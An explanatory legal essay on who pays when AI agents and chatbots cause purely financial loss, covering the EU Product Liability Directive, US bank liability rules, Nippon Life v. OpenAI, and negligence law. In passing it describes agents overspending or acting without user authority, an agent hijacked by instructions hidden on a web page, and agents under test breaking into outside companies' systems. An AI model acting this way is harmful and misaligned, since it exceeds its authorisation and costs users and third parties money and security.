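If Ingrid's coding assistant deletes her only family photographs, its developer may have to compensate her under the Product Liability Directive (PLD). If the assistant instead uses her bank login to send her savings to a stranger, the developer owes her nothing under the directive, however badly it built the assistant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article for French businesses, explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as its manufacturer, so the same rule applies to that company.

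Purely financial loss is probably the widest gap in no-fault liability for AI. People ask chatbots and agents to shop, fill in tax returns, draft contracts and pick investments, and a mistake in these tasks usually costs money without physically injuring anyone.

### Why lawmakers leave out lost money

One reason is the number of possible claims, as in the case of the ship turbines. A false statement can cost money to everyone who relies on it, whereas a fire burns only what is near it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the books of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender who trusted the certificate lost its money. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay for mere carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

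AI makes this worry more serious. If a chatbot gives the same wrong tax answer to a million people and each loses €200, a single error costs €200 million. An insurer would find that risk very hard to price.

Another reason is that lawmakers, like American judges applying the economic loss rule, think the parties should divide financial risk by contract. If a developer had to cover its users' investment losses, it would have to charge everyone more, including people who only use the system to find recipes.

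Economists add that one person's financial loss is often another person's gain. If an agent pays €500 too much for a used car, the seller is €500 richer, whereas a car that burns is lost to everyone. The argument doesn't cover money spent on lawyers or on cleaning up after a computer intrusion, which pays for work that nobody would otherwise have needed.

The usual reply is that consumer contracts rarely divide the risk in practice, because the developer writes the terms and often excludes or caps financial losses. People without a contract with the developer cannot rely on one.

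The worry about endless claims is also weaker when the claimants are a developer's own customers, because the developer knows how many it has and a law could limit how much each may claim. The arguments against liability justify limiting it, but they do not clearly justify excluding all financial loss.

### An agent spends its user's money

Julia, who lives in Chicago, gives an AI agent her online banking login and asks it to buy a second-hand bicycle for at most $600. The agent pays $2,600 to a private seller, who refuses to take the bicycle back.

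Her bank will probably tell her that she must bear the loss. On a call with investors on 13 October 2026, JPMorgan executives said that customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they did not want (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). That comment was not a contract term. By late November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America had warned customers about such liability and tightened their rules on outside access to accounts (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that the warnings also cover hacked agents.

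From 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

US federal law limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and banks cannot remove that protection by contract. An earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* sets out the limits for a stolen password. A customer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. After that, the limit is generally $500, but a customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank statement may have to bear all later losses.

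These limits apply only if the person who made the transfer had no authority to make it and the customer gained nothing from it. Julia gave the agent her login, and she has the bicycle. The official interpretation of the federal rule covers a similar case, in which a customer lets a relative use her account and the relative spends more than she allowed. The customer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's transfers. A court could easily treat an agent the same way. Julia would then bear the full $2,600, although a thief who took the same amount might have cost her only $50.

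A hijacked agent is a harder case. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page that make the agent send him $2,600. The bank can argue that Julia authorised the agent, and she can reply that she never authorised the criminal and got nothing for her money. Her argument seems better, because the federal limits exist largely to protect people from thieves. But the banks' warnings suggest that they would contest it.

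EU law starts from a similar position. Under the 2015 directive on payment services, a customer bears at most €50 of the loss from an unauthorised payment, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Giving a password to an agent the bank has forbidden might count as gross negligence.

The banks have a reasonable case for refusing to pay. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that large American banks have found outside agents in customers' accounts, some apparently acting independently of their users' instructions. Banks often cannot tell whether an agent has the customer's permission. EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But if banks really cannot tell whether an agent has permission, making them pay would force them to insure software they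 neither chose nor inspected.

Julia cannot inspect the software either. The developer is in the best position to prevent the mistake, for example by having the agent stop at the user's spending limit. If Julia lived in the EU, her right to the missing $2,000 would depend on national law and on any cap in the contract.

A bad purchase is easier to undo than a bad trade. Consumers in the EU can usually return online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. This right does not apply to purchases from private sellers or to shares, whose price can fall while the buyer is deciding.

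Some companies try to prevent such losses by limiting what agents can do. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). The customer has to approve every trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. This stops an agent from trading without permission, but not from recommending a bad investment. A customer who approves that investment may find it harder to blame anyone else.

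Meta is developing a standard, nicknamed Poppy, that would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and show that it has the customer's permission. Banks could then tell agents from customers more easily, but somebody would still have to decide who pays when an agent with permission makes a mistake.

### A stranger pays for a chatbot's advice

Julia at least chose to use an agent. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the company that says it lost money never used the chatbot.

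In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim with Nippon, an insurer, for long-term disability benefits. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer explained that she had signed away that right. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen, which the court denied. She then added Nippon to another lawsuit she had begun.

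According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon counts more than 60 filings across the two cases. Nippon says they included an invented citation and unfounded accusations against one of its own lawyers. In the United States, each side normally pays its own legal costs, so a company can lose a lot of money defending against a weak lawsuit, even if it wins.

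Nippon sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practised law without a licence. The last claim relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish finds this odd because a 1917 statute, which bars corporations from providing legal services, seems to fit better.

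OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that software that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent the claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It says OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on agents that broke into another company's systems, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

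Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal work while calling it a mere text predictor. The two positions are less contradictory than he suggests, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. The report on the break-in also gives Nippon little support, because an agent's persistence in a security test does not show that anybody wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement. Nippon has a better argument about what OpenAI itself knew, but OpenAI could know that people use ChatGPT for lawsuits without knowing about this settlement.

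Stanford Law School argues that the dispute is really about product liability. Nippon's other claims require intent, but a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without meaning any harm, so this approach would largely remove that problem. However, the Illinois Supreme Court has generally barred product liability claims for purely financial loss since *Moorman v. National Tank* (1982), so such a claim would generally not cover Nippon's legal fees.

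It also wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. A Stanford Law School article points out that OpenAI could obey only by redesigning ChatGPT, and that the court would have to specify which answers the chatbot must refuse. The article suggests that a chatbot should ask for missing facts and raise counterarguments before drafting a court document, and refer the user to a lawyer if the case involves, for example, a final judgment.

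A stricter ban could harm people who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people who represented themselves. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion since.

### An agent breaks in during a test

The AI Office is looking into some of the 2026 incidents in which models being tested entered outside organisations' computer systems, but any fine it imposed would not compensate those organisations.

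Suppose an AI agent gets into the servers of a small web-hosting firm. It deletes nothing, but the firm spends €80,000 on security experts to confirm that. The firm cannot recover this money under the PLD, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

If the agent had also destroyed a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim, but the manufacturer would argue that the product was not yet available. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays.

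The developer would say that a test comes before such use and that, in any case, it ran the test in California. The customer could cite *Veedfald*, in which a Danish hospital could not escape liability by arguing that its defective fluid had never left its control. But the case gives her only limited help, because the hospital was using the fluid for its intended purpose, on a patient, whereas a developer tests a model to find out whether it is ready for use.

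Her case is stronger if the developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The developer might reply that the test version was a different product, particularly if it had removed some of the usual safeguards. No court appears to have decided whether that matters.

### What negligence law still offers

The hosting firm can still sue for negligence under national law. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so its chances depend heavily on where it is:

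- In France, anyone whose fault causes damage has to repair it, and the law does not exclude financial loss as a category. The firm could claim the €80,000 if it proved that the developer was careless and that the cost followed directly from the break-in.
- In Germany, the main negligence rule protects health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. The firm would have a better chance if the agent had corrupted its files, or if the developer had broken a law that is meant to protect firms like it.

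English law, which is outside the EU system, also usually refuses negligence claims for purely financial loss, but it makes an exception for advice. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable answer. The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that someone who takes responsibility for the accuracy of a statement can be liable for financial loss. But the bank won because it had given its answer "without responsibility".

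A chatbot developer's notice about possible mistakes might not work in the same way, because later British legislation requires such disclaimers to be reasonable or fair. Air Canada lost a negligence claim over its chatbot's advice on fares, but that case concerned the airline's own services. A general-purpose chatbot has a weaker connection to each transaction.

Proving carelessness is often the hardest part. The hosting firm would need to know how the developer isolated the agent and whether anyone had warned that the isolation might fail. The PLD's disclosure rules do not help because they apply only to claims under that directive. A developer's public account of what went wrong may be the best evidence the firm can get without a court order.

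### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. The proposal applied to fault-based claims outside contracts. Taylor Wessing notes that it covered any type of damage, including purely financial loss, and any injured party, including companies. As drafted, it therefore covered cases that the PLD leaves out.

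It would have made these claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a claimant had proved that a company was at fault, the court could also have presumed that this fault led to the AI system's harmful behaviour, if that was reasonably likely.

However, the proposal would only have helped people prove claims they already had. It left each country to decide which losses people can claim for, so a German court could still have refused to compensate the hosting firm for its €80,000 loss. The disclosure rule would not have helped much either, because it covered only high-risk systems, and a general model in a test is not normally one. For other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

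In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and said it would consider whether to propose something else. Taylor Wessing found the decision understandable, given the proposal's limited scope. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

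### The argument over bringing it back

The incidents during testing revived the subject of liability, which took up much of the European Parliament's debate on a global framework for AI on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger, which has to pay for the damage if the charger explodes in somebody's house.

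Her comparison works for injuries, but the PLD already covers those. The comparison does not support compensation for financial loss, because when a charger simply stops working, its maker does not owe the user for a missed business call. Treating AI companies exactly like other manufacturers would not change Julia's or Nippon's position.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act and needs less regulation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has likewise said the act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. New liability rules would be costly, especially for small developers that cannot afford insurance against rare but expensive claims. But the AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, and it gives the hosting firm no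 right to its €80,000.

The disagreement only partly follows party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that several members of parliament see gaps in the law. He named van Sparrentak, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

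A narrow law on break-ins by AI agents would be easier to justify than no-fault liability for every bad answer. The hosting firm never agreed to the test, gained nothing from it and could not have negotiated a contract about it. The developer chose whether to run the test and how securely to isolate the agent. The law could also limit claims to the owners of the systems the agent entered, which would largely answer Cardozo's worry about endless claimants. It would not help Julia, whose ability to recover her losses would still depend on her contracts. The Commission does not appear to have proposed any new liability law by early December 2026.
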